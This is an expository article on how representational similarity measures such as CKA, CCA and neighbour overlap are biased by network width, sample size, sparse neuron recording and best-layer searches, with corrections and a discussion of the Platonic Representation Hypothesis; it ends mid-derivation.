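# Bias in Measures of Similarity Between Neural Network Representations

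## Representations, similarity measures and the claim of convergence

A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns a single number for how similar that activity is. Neuroscientists devised some of these formulas to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models. Machine learning researchers borrowed them, added their own, and now use them to compare networks that differ in architecture, training data, or even the kind of data they process. Much of the recent interest comes from a 2024 claim that the scores rise as models get larger and better because the models are converging on a common way of representing the world. But the scores also depend on features of the comparison itself, such as the size of the networks or the number of inputs. The problem of bias in similarity measures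 is how to tell these effects apart from convergence.

### What a representation is

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. When a vision model is shown a photograph of a dog, a layer with 1,024 neurons produces a list of 1,024 numbers, which is the model's representation of the photograph at that layer. The length of the list, d, is the layer's width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Running n test inputs through the network produces one such list per input, and together the lists form a table with n rows and d columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty measures, starts from this table. In a comparison of two networks, X is the table for one and Y is the table for the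 other.

X and Y can't be compared column by column, neuron 1 against neuron 1, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, and the connecting weights to match, without changing the function the network computes. The widths often differ too, so some neurons have no counterpart. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that one can also change the activations by multiplying them by any invertible matrix A, and keep the network's output the same by multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A. In practice, Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, observed that the structure of representations varies greatly even among networks trained on identical tasks.

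Neuroscientists had faced the same difficulty with brains, because nobody knows which neuron in a monkey corresponds to which unit in a computer model. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a way around it. Each input is treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Although the axes of two networks don't correspond, each point in one network's space has a counterpart in the other's, because both networks received the same inputs. Researchers can therefore measure the distances between inputs within each network, then compare the two sets of distances. If a photograph of a dog lies near one of a wolf and far from one of a teapot in both networks, their representations are similar in that respect, even if their individual neurons respond differently.

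This only works if row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same item. Two vision models can be given the same images, but a vision model and a language model share no inputs, so researchers use captioned images, where item i is a picture for one model and its caption for the other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did this with Wikipedia images and captions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For each model, they took the inner product of every pair of representations (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), which is large when the two lists point in similar directions. These values form the Gram matrix, XXᵀ for one model and YYᵀ for the other, which is n by n however wide the network is.

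### The standard measures and what each one ignores

Every measure ignores some differences between X and Y. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual ones: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, rescaling it uniformly, shifting it, and applying an arbitrary invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others. The more of these a measure ignores, the more pairs of networks count as identical. In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, meaning that each column has its average subtracted, so shifts do not affect the measures. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

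Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares the two Gram matrices. Read each matrix as one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the lists:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The second form follows from an identity that Kornblith and colleagues use to motivate the measure. The sum of the products of matching Gram entries over all pairs of inputs equals the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs of neurons, one from each network. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it along one direction does not. CKA weights the match between principal direction i in one network and principal direction j in the other by the product of their variances (principal directions are the axes along which the points spread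 most), so widely spread directions count for much more than narrow ones.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is older and more permissive. It searches for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower network, of width p, has run out of directions. The score is the average

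CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

or the average of the squares. Because the search runs over all possible weights, any invertible linear map of X or Y leaves the result unchanged.

Researchers disagree about whether this invariance is desirable. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted a measure that ignores linear maps, and the argument from the matrix A and its inverse supports them. Kornblith and colleagues objected on two grounds. The first is a theorem that no measure with this invariance can distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of test inputs, as happens when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and none of the inputs is redundant. A weighted sum of that many neurons can reproduce any pattern across the inputs, so a perfect match always exists. The second is that the lengths of the directions carry information. Networks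 that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, and training proceeds fastest along high-variance directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common training operation that amounts to an invertible linear map yet changes how a network behaves. The objections seem to me stronger for wide layers, and nearly all layers in current models are wide.

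Two variants of CCA try to keep its flexibility while giving less weight to directions that barely matter. SVCCA, from Raghu and colleagues, first discards the smallest principal directions, usually keeping enough to cover 99 percent of the variance, and then runs CCA on what is left. The price is that SVCCA ignores a general linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same. PWCCA, from Morcos, keeps every correlation but weights each one by how much it accounts for in the original activations:

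PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found in X and xⱼ is the column of activations of neuron j. The weights are computed from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute values over individual neurons, so even a rotation of X can change the score.

Representational similarity analysis, RSA, is the neuroscientists' method. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give it in three steps: record the activity pattern for each input, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, and correlate the two resulting tables. With Dₓ(i, j) for the distance between inputs i and j in one network and Dᵧ(i, j) for the same pair in the other,

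RSA(X, Y) = corr(Dₓ(i, j), Dᵧ(i, j)) over all pairs i < j

The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses only the ranking of the distances. The choice of distance determines which changes RSA ignores. With Euclidean distance, RSA is unaffected by rotations, shifts and rescaling. With cosine distance, which measures angles from the origin, it is unaffected by rotations and rescaling but not by shifts. The popular "correlation distance" subtracts each pattern's average over the neurons, and since that average depends on the axes, a rotation can change the score. Two papers that both report "RSA" may therefore use different definitions of sameness.

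Procrustes distance lays one cloud of points over the other as well as it can and measures what mismatch remains:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s)

Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Zero means a perfect fit, and lower values mean a closer fit. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that the second form also works for networks of different widths, and that the result is a metric, so distances among several networks obey the triangle inequality. Plain Procrustes distance depends on overall scale, and *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that does not. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalisation, the average difference between what decoders extract from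 two representations bounds their Procrustes distance from above and below.

Neighbour overlap, or mKNN (for mutual k-nearest neighbours), discards nearly all of this geometry. For each input i, find the set Aₖ(i) of its k nearest inputs in one model and the set Bₖ(i) in the other, and average the shared fraction:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

The score is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both models and 0 if no input shares any. Random pairing gives k/(n − 1) on average. The score stays the same as long as the neighbour sets do, even if the order within a set changes. Huh and colleagues chose this measure after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind of data. They argued that CKA is too strict for the purpose because it takes account of how far apart each model places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and precision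 about those distances may not matter.

### Four inputs on a line

A small example shows how much these measures can disagree. Two models each have a single neuron, so each represents an input as one number. Model A represents four inputs as 0, 1, 3 and 7. Model B represents the same inputs, in the same order, as 0, 3, 1 and 7. The only difference is that the values for the second and third inputs are swapped.

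With one neuron per model, linear CKA equals the squared correlation. The average is 2.75 in both models, so the centred values are −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25 in A, and −2.75, 0.25, −1.75 and 4.25 in B. Multiplying them pairwise and adding gives 7.5625 − 0.4375 − 0.4375 + 18.0625 = 24.75. The sum of squares is 28.75 in each model. The correlation is 24.75 / 28.75 = 0.86, and its square is 0.74.

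In A, the single nearest neighbours of inputs 1 to 4 are inputs 2, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. In B, they are inputs 3, 3, 1 and 2. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both A and B, so the overlap is 0.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Value for the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.74 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | shift, any invertible linear map | 0.86 |
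| SVCCA | shift, rotation, rescaling; other linear maps only if the retained directions stay the same | 0.86 |
| PWCCA | shift, uniform rescaling | 0.86 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | anything that keeps the ranking of all distances | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | shift, rotation, reflection | 2.83 (0 is a perfect fit) |
| mKNN, k = 1 | anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 0 |
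| mKNN, k = 2 | anything that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours | 1 |

Two standard measures give very different scores for the same pair of models. CKA is fairly high, at 0.74, while the nearest-neighbor score with k = 1 is 0, the lowest possible. With k = 2, the nearest-neighbor score rises to 1, because both models group three of the inputs together and place input 4 far from them. CKA also depends heavily on input 4, and falls to 0.02 without it. All of these scores are calculated correctly. They differ because the two models' representations have a similar coarse layout but different nearest neighbors.

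### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. This model would represent the joint distribution of the events in the world that generate the data. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Images and sentences are like those shadows, and a model that accounts for enough of them would have to capture the structure of the world that produces them. Larger models, more data and more varied tasks should all push networks toward this shared model. The paper's best-known evidence is that stronger language models share more neighbours with vision models.

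The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that representations of different models grow more alike as the models become larger or more capable. The second concerns what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models may approach a shared statistical model of the structure behind their observations, from a stronger one, on which they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. A similarity score computed from two networks can show at most that they agree with each other. Two models could agree because both have learned the same quirk of internet data, so the claim that they recover the structure of reality needs a separate argument.

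Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside networks, have a practical reason to care whether models share representations. Their work is laborious and mostly proceeds one model at a time. If representations are shared, a finding about one model might hold for the next, and the tools might carry over too. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests this directly by learning affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) between the internal states of two language models. It uses these maps to transfer probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off the activations, and steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change what the model does. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) explores whether vectors from small models can steer large ones, though it also cites an independent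 study with mixed or negative results for affine maps. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that such transfers will work. Klabunde and colleagues warn that representational and functional similarity need not go together, since networks with the same outputs may have dissimilar representations, and a measure may ignore differences that matter.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that proponents of language-only learning have taken the convergence hypothesis as support for their approach. Their reasoning is that if every modality leads to the same representation, one may as well train on text, which is the most convenient.

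All of this depends on how much agreement the scores indicate. The neighbour overlap between vision and language models in the 2024 paper reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left it open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. It is more useful to compare such scores with the same-modality ceiling, the agreement between two good models of the same kind of data, than with 1. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured cross-modal agreement and this ceiling on the same Wikipedia data. The best pair of layers from a vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. Agreement across modalities was between a quarter and a third of the ceiling.

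However, the fraction depends on the measure. On a different set of images with long machine-written captions, Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision ceiling under CKA but only 51 to 58 percent under RSA. The ceiling also depends on which vision models are compared. RSA was about 0.95 for models of the same family and 0.82 across families. Two vision models receive the same picture, while a caption leaves things out. Some of the gap between vision and language models may therefore reflect missing information, and some may reflect differences in how the models arrange the information they both have.

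### What counts as bias

Bias here means the part of a similarity score, or of a trend in such scores, that comes from how the networks were compared rather than from the claimed relation between them. This definition is wider than the statistical one, in which a formula is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. CKA can be biased in the statistical sense, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* uses the word in that sense. But if a researcher applies a statistically unbiased formula to every pair of layers and reports the highest result, that score can still be partly due to the search.

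*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such contributions, one that grows with the width of the networks and one that grows with their depth. Because these contributions increase with model size, they can produce a rising trend in similarity even without convergence. A constant bias, such as 0.1 added to every score, would make the scores too high but leave the trend unchanged. Bias can also hide agreement that exists, for instance when the captions are too short to describe what both models have encoded.

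Random error makes the score slightly higher or lower each time another thousand captioned images are drawn. Unlike bias, these deviations cancel over many draws. Herbst and colleagues repeated their draws five times on several datasets and reported the spread. Repeating the draws shows how noisy a score is, but it cannot reveal an excess present in every draw, so a biased score may still be reproducible.

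It is harder to distinguish bias from a correct answer to a different question. In the four-point example, CKA correctly shows that the overall layouts are similar, and mKNN correctly shows that no input keeps its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the dispute over convergence has this form. They order the possible tests of agreement by strength and note that the idealised Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, while its main evidence concerns only neighbour sets, a much weaker test. Neighbour overlap is a sound basis for claiming shared neighbours, but the score is biased relative to a claim of shared geometry because the measure ignores distances.

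It can be hard to tell whether a change in a similarity score reflects the models or the measure. Neighbour overlap between image and language models falls sharply when researchers add inputs and keep the number of neighbours, k, fixed. Koepke and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the k nearest neighbours lie closer when there are more inputs, which makes the test finer and explains at least part of the drop.

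## Chance similarity in wide networks

Two networks with nothing in common can score well above zero on CKA, and the score rises as the networks get wider if the set of test inputs stays fixed. A short calculation gives the size of this effect, but how to correct for it is less settled, partly because a second bias lowers scores when researchers record only some of a network's neurons.

### More neurons than inputs

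Chance agreement is worst for measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure can't distinguish between layers of rank n, where n is the number of test images. To see why, suppose X and Y each have n rows, p columns and rank n. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′, so the first n rows give XA = Y. Since an invertible linear map takes X to Y, the measure must give both the same score against any third network. With 1,000 test images, a list of 1,000 random numbers per image therefore scores the same as a 1,000-neuron layer of a trained network, provided both have rank 1,000.

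CCA has this invariance, and its scores become unreliable well before the width reaches n. Shuffling the inputs of one network breaks the correspondence between the rows of X and Y, but the average squared canonical correlation is still about d/(n − 1), where d is the width of the wider layer. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score 0.50 on average if each has 512 neurons, and 1 if each has 1,023.

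### The chance baseline of CKA

CKA is invariant to rotations but not to all linear maps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its chance agreement comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is a representation's inner product with itself, or its squared length, which is always positive. Shuffling one network's inputs reorders the rows and columns of its Gram matrix together, so diagonal entries are still compared with diagonal entries. Each input's similarity to itself therefore raises CKA even when the two networks' inputs are mismatched.

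The average over all shuffles is easy to compute exactly. Call the centred Gram matrices K and L, and write tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. Centring makes all the entries of L add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −tr L. After a random shuffle, the average entry of L is tr L / n at a diagonal position and −tr L / (n(n − 1)) at any other. Multiplying by the entries of K and adding gives

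average of ⟨K, L⟩ = (tr K · tr L) / n + (tr K · tr L) / (n(n − 1)) = (tr K · tr L) / (n − 1)

Shuffling doesn't change ‖K‖ or ‖L‖, so dividing by them gives the chance baseline:

average CKA = √(PR(K) · PR(L)) / (n − 1), with PR(K) = (tr K)² / ‖K‖² = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, up to a constant factor, and PR is the participation ratio, the usual measure of effective dimension. If the variance is equal along r directions and zero along the rest, PR is r. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a PR of 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because the first direction has more variance than the others. Shi and colleagues state the baseline in this form and trace it to older statistical work on the RV coefficient, which is the same quantity as linear CKA. The formula holds for any two representations that vary at all across the inputs, whether or not their features are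 random.

In the previous section's four-point example, each model has one neuron, so its effective dimension is 1. The chance baseline is 1/3, a large part of the observed similarity of 0.74.

For layers whose features are independent Gaussian numbers, the baseline depends only on n and d. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is then about d, while the other entries are positive or negative at random with a typical size of √d. The squares of the n diagonal entries add up to about nd², and those of the roughly n² other entries to about n²d. Only the diagonal part matches by chance, so for two layers of width d

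average CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The baseline with 1,024 inputs is 0.11 for layers of 128 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. The table gives more values, and the baseline for neighbour overlap with k = 10.

| Test inputs | CKA, d = 128 | CKA, d = 512 | CKA, d = 2,048 | mKNN, k = 10, any width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.079 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
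| 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.002 |

Gröger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting pairs of neurons instead of pairs of inputs. Two unrelated neurons of unit variance have a true covariance of zero, but the square of their measured covariance over n inputs averages 1/(n − 1). Two layers of 4,096 neurons each have nearly 17 million such pairs. Each accidental covariance is tiny, but CKA sums their squares, so positive and negative values can't cancel.

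Width also inflates the scores of networks that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues construct two representations by mixing a shared Gaussian signal with separate noise, in proportions that make the true CKA (its value with unlimited inputs) equal to ρ². They prove that with the number of inputs n fixed, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width d grows, whatever ρ is. Counting entries as before gives a measured value of about (d + nρ²) / (n + d). For a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 at d = 128 and 0.85 at d = 4,096. If b is the chance baseline d/(n + d), the expression equals b + (1 − b)ρ², so real similarity can move the score only within the range from b to 1.

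Width affects the baseline only through effective dimension. If a layer of 4,096 neurons had an effective dimension of 50, its baseline with 1,024 inputs would be 0.05 rather than 0.80. The Gaussian figures are close to a worst case for a given width, since independent features of equal variance spread the representation over as many directions as possible.

### Why neighbour overlap ignores width

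The baseline of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width d, because an input has exactly k neighbours however many neurons the layer has. After a shuffle, an input's k neighbours in one network are a random choice from the n − 1 other inputs, relative to its neighbours in the other network. Each therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among those neighbours. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the setting Huh and colleagues used, the baseline is just under 0.01, about a sixteenth of the 0.16 they reported between vision and language models.

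Gröger and colleagues measured how other scores behave on unrelated data. Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does. PWCCA is close to its ceiling once the width reaches n. Mean CCA peaks near d = n and then falls in proportion to n/d, as expected if n − 1 perfect correlations are averaged over d directions. SVCCA hardly changes, because it first reduces each layer to a small number of directions. RSA stays near zero because it correlates only the distances between different inputs, so it has no diagonal to match, and because the correlation subtracts the average distance.

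### Random matrices, shuffled brain scans and noise

In one experiment, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared a fixed 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of Gaussian random numbers with a second random matrix that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as columns were added, while two corrected versions stayed at zero. The paper describes ordinary CKA as driven to its maximum, but an approximation it cites implies that CKA levels off near 0.71 in this design, because the fixed matrix has only as many columns as rows. Chance CKA approaches 1 only if the widths of both matrices grow.

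The same paper then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with responses in several visual areas of the brain, recorded while three people viewed 720 images in an MRI scanner. The researchers repeated each comparison after shuffling the images, which destroys any real correspondence. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. Corrected CKA was zero for shuffled data and positive, though small, for the correct order in several areas. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later ones.

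Differences in size between brain areas can make comparisons with network layers misleading. V1, the first visual area, averaged 997 measured points per person, while the left fusiform face area averaged 112. Under the Gaussian formula for unequal widths, if the measurements were independent noise, the same network layer would score about twice as high against V1 as against the face area. A researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that the layer resembles early vision.

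Gröger and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, using pairs of independent matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They drew the features from Gaussian distributions and from others with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with d/n throughout, and neighbour overlap stayed near k/n. The choice of distribution made little difference.

Adding noise can raise uncorrected CKA, because noise spreads the variance over many more directions and so raises the baseline. For example, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 10 each have a baseline of 0.01 with 1,024 inputs. Adding strong independent noise to all 4,096 neurons of both raises the baseline towards 0.80. In a test by Gröger and colleagues, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6 after noise had made a shared signal undetectable.

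A corrected measure gives more sensible results. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had a language model write a description from each of 1,024 image captions. They averaged its internal states over the 128 tokens (word fragments) it generated and used debiased CKA to compare these averages with a vision model's representations of the images. They then made 100 noisy versions of the averages by adding random noise. The clean averages scored higher than the noisy versions when the captions were correct, but not when they were shuffled.

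### Debiased CKA

Since the trouble comes from the diagonal, the most direct correction removes it. Debiased CKA rests on an unbiased estimator of the quantity in CKA's numerator, and one can compute it in three steps:

1. Form the two Gram matrices and set their diagonals to zero.
2. Centre each matrix using the remaining entries. From the entry in row i and column j, subtract the total of row i divided by n − 2 and the total of column j divided by n − 2, then add the total of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Keep the diagonal at zero.
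3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two adjusted matrices, as in ordinary CKA.

The divisors make the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to zero. These entries therefore average zero, and each has an expected value of zero after a random shuffle, so the chance baseline is exactly zero at every width. Scores now range from −1 to 1, and small negative values are normal for unrelated networks.

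Random error remains after the bias is removed. Shi and colleagues show that the square of debiased CKA averages 2/(n(n − 3)) under shuffling, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the typical deviation from zero is 0.0014, regardless of width. With four inputs, it is 0.71. The two models in the four-point example have an ordinary CKA of 0.74 and a debiased CKA of −0.10, and neither value gives much evidence about whether the models are related.

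### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing in this form works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure for any similarity score, which estimates the baseline by shuffling instead of deriving it. For a single pair of layers it runs as follows:

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network K times and compute the score each time. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.
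3. Put s and the K shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the entry at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

The last step assumes that the score has a maximum of 1. It maps the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. Subtracting τ removes the baseline b in the earlier formula b + (1 − b)ρ², and dividing by 1 − τ corrects for the factor 1 − b, so the calibrated score is close to the true ρ² if τ is close to b. A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, the true value in the earlier example.

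The shuffled scores also give a p-value, equal to (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s) / (K + 1). With 200 shuffles, it can't be smaller than 1/201 (about 0.005). With four inputs, one can list all 24 possible pairings. Three of them, including the observed one, give a CKA of at least 0.74, so the p-value is 3/24 = 0.125. The observed CKA of 0.74 is below the threshold of 0.93, so the calibrated score is zero.

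These guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that if the networks are unrelated, the observed pairing is as likely as any shuffled one. The assumption fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose a test set contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos. Shuffling all the frames freely breaks up the videos as well as the pairing, so the shuffled scores no longer show how unrelated networks would score on such data. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which move whole groups or move items only within a group.

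In their synthetic tests, unrelated representations received a positive calibrated score no more than 5 percent of the time, in line with the theoretical guarantee. Calibrated CKA was also close to debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two methods make the correction in different ways. The p-value can rule out only the complete absence of a relationship, and with a thousand inputs even a very weak relationship will pass the test.

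Rescaling can also change which of two pairs of models looks more similar. Suppose a small pair has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.05, while a large pair has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. The large pair has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, 0.20 compared with 0.26. Shi and colleagues prove that such reversals must occur when the baseline grows fast enough, both for layers fixed in advance and for a maximum over many layers. In the Gaussian model, the reversal is correct because the true similarity is lower for the large pair. For trained networks, it is correct only to the extent that chance and real agreement combine as they do in that model.

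### The opposite bias: too few neurons

So far we have assumed that the recorded neurons are the whole representation. In neuroscience they almost never are, since an electrode array records perhaps a thousand neurons out of many millions. When only some of the neurons are recorded, measured similarity tends to be too low.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace this to the denominator of debiased CKA. The numerator compares the neurons of one network with those of another. The denominator compares each network with itself, so every neuron also meets itself, and these terms are always positive. They make the denominator too large and the score too small. If Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ the effective dimension of the full population, then for two populations a and b

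average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ) · (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b))

With γ = 300 and 200 recorded neurons on each side, two populations that agree perfectly score about 0.40 when CKA is corrected only for the inputs. This setting is close to that of the paper's synthetic test, in which every neuron is a random weighted sum of the same Gaussian inputs and the true CKA is 1. Ordinary CKA would be roughly 0.6 with 200 inputs, which is closer to the true value because its biases partly offset each other.

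The new estimator extends the idea behind debiased CKA from inputs to neurons. When a population is compared with itself, the estimator subtracts the contribution of each neuron paired with itself. In the synthetic test, it recovered a value near 1 even with few neurons. Some bias remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is itself biased, but averaging the estimates over repeated recordings before taking the ratio reduces it.

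Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the same loss in terms of principal directions. With only a few neurons, the principal directions of the sample differ from those of the population. A direction with enough variance changes little. Below a critical variance, set by the ratio of inputs to neurons, the sampled direction mixes with the others until it is almost unrelated to the original. Both CKA and CCA depend on how well the directions of two networks match, so this mixing makes a real match look weaker. They checked this on ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, by comparing random samples of a layer's neurons with the full layer. The score should be 1, but it dropped sharply when the samples were small.

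Their correction assumes that the variances of the full population fall off as a power law and fits the exponent to the recorded data. It then uses the fitted variances to calculate how far each sampled direction should have drifted, and searches for the population-level match between directions that best explains the observed match. The method can recover only the leading directions, because sampling destroys the information about the weaker ones. It also depends on the assumed power law, which is common in brain data.

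### Whether wider networks really agree more

Even when researchers can read out every neuron in an artificial network, what counts as "real" agreement depends on whether they treat a layer as complete or as a sample, so the upward bias is not the only concern. Gröger and colleagues fed the same Gaussian inputs to pairs of random, untrained networks. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and they concluded that the rise was an artefact. By contrast, Chun and colleagues used random linear neurons on shared Gaussian inputs as their example of perfect agreement.

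The two tests are similar, but their results can differ because they depend on the dimension of the inputs. A random linear map with many more output dimensions than input dimensions nearly preserves the inner products between inputs, so two such maps arrange the inputs in nearly the same way. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the layer has neurons, each map keeps a different random part of the inputs. For 300-dimensional inputs, the formula of Chun and colleagues gives an average debiased CKA between two random linear networks of 0.40 at 200 neurons and 0.93 at 4,096. Shuffling does not remove this increase, because the wider networks do have more similar geometry, even though neither has learned anything.

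*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that width brings real agreement in trained networks too, by another mechanism. It cautions that intuitions from random matrices may not carry over to modern models, whose representations are highly structured. It describes a representation as approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as "animal" or "outdoors". A model has more attributes than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and an input with one attribute will look slightly as if it had others. This interference differs between models and makes them disagree. A wider layer can keep the directions further apart, which reduces the interference and makes the similarity from shared attributes clearer.

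To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a small number of active features, on the representations of 30 models. The feature directions did overlap less in wider models, but the inner products between the representations themselves did not shrink with width. The paper takes the second result as evidence against the explanation from random matrices, since random vectors become closer to perpendicular as their dimension grows.

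The objection applies less to the baseline itself than to the use of random matrices to illustrate it, because the shuffling formula also holds for structured representations and needs only their effective dimensions. Gröger and colleagues also tested the correction on real vision models, comparing models within each of two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The calibration threshold rose with the combined width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88, so the baseline grows with width in at least some trained networks. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the baseline grows enough to account for a trend in raw scores.

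The finding about inner products is harder to reconcile with this, because representations that stay equally far from perpendicular should not gain many effective dimensions. One possible explanation is that all the representations in a model share a large common component, which would keep their raw inner products high but which CKA removes by centring.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. Researchers can distinguish them by adding test inputs, because chance agreement shrinks towards zero while agreement due to better-separated features remains. For two layers of 4,096 independent Gaussian features, bringing the chance baseline down to 0.05 takes about 78,000 inputs. Debiased CKA removes the baseline with far fewer inputs and should still show any agreement that wider layers gain from reduced interference.

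## Choosing the best-matching layers

The chance baselines above apply to a single pair of layers. A researcher comparing two whole models must also choose which layers to compare, and the layer of a language model that best matches a vision model could be at any depth. Researchers usually score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues did this for their vision and language models, and Gröger and colleagues point to the same practice in earlier comparisons of networks with each other and with brains. The highest score supports the claim that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other.

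Searching for the best-matching layers favours deep models because they have more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while models with 40 and 60 layers have 2,400. Chance agreement varies from pair to pair, and the highest score tends to come from a pair with a lot of it. If two models share nothing and each pair independently has a 5 percent chance of scoring above some level, the probability that at least one pair does so is 19 percent with four pairs and 99.9 percent with 144.

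### How fast the maximum grows

Gröger and colleagues put a ceiling on this effect. Let M be the number of layer pairs. Assume that for unrelated models every score S has the same average μ, and that high scores are at least as rare as under a bell curve of spread σ, so that the probability of S ≥ μ + t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The maximum reaches μ + t only if at least one pair does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

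P(max ≥ μ + t) ≤ M · exp(−t²/2σ²)

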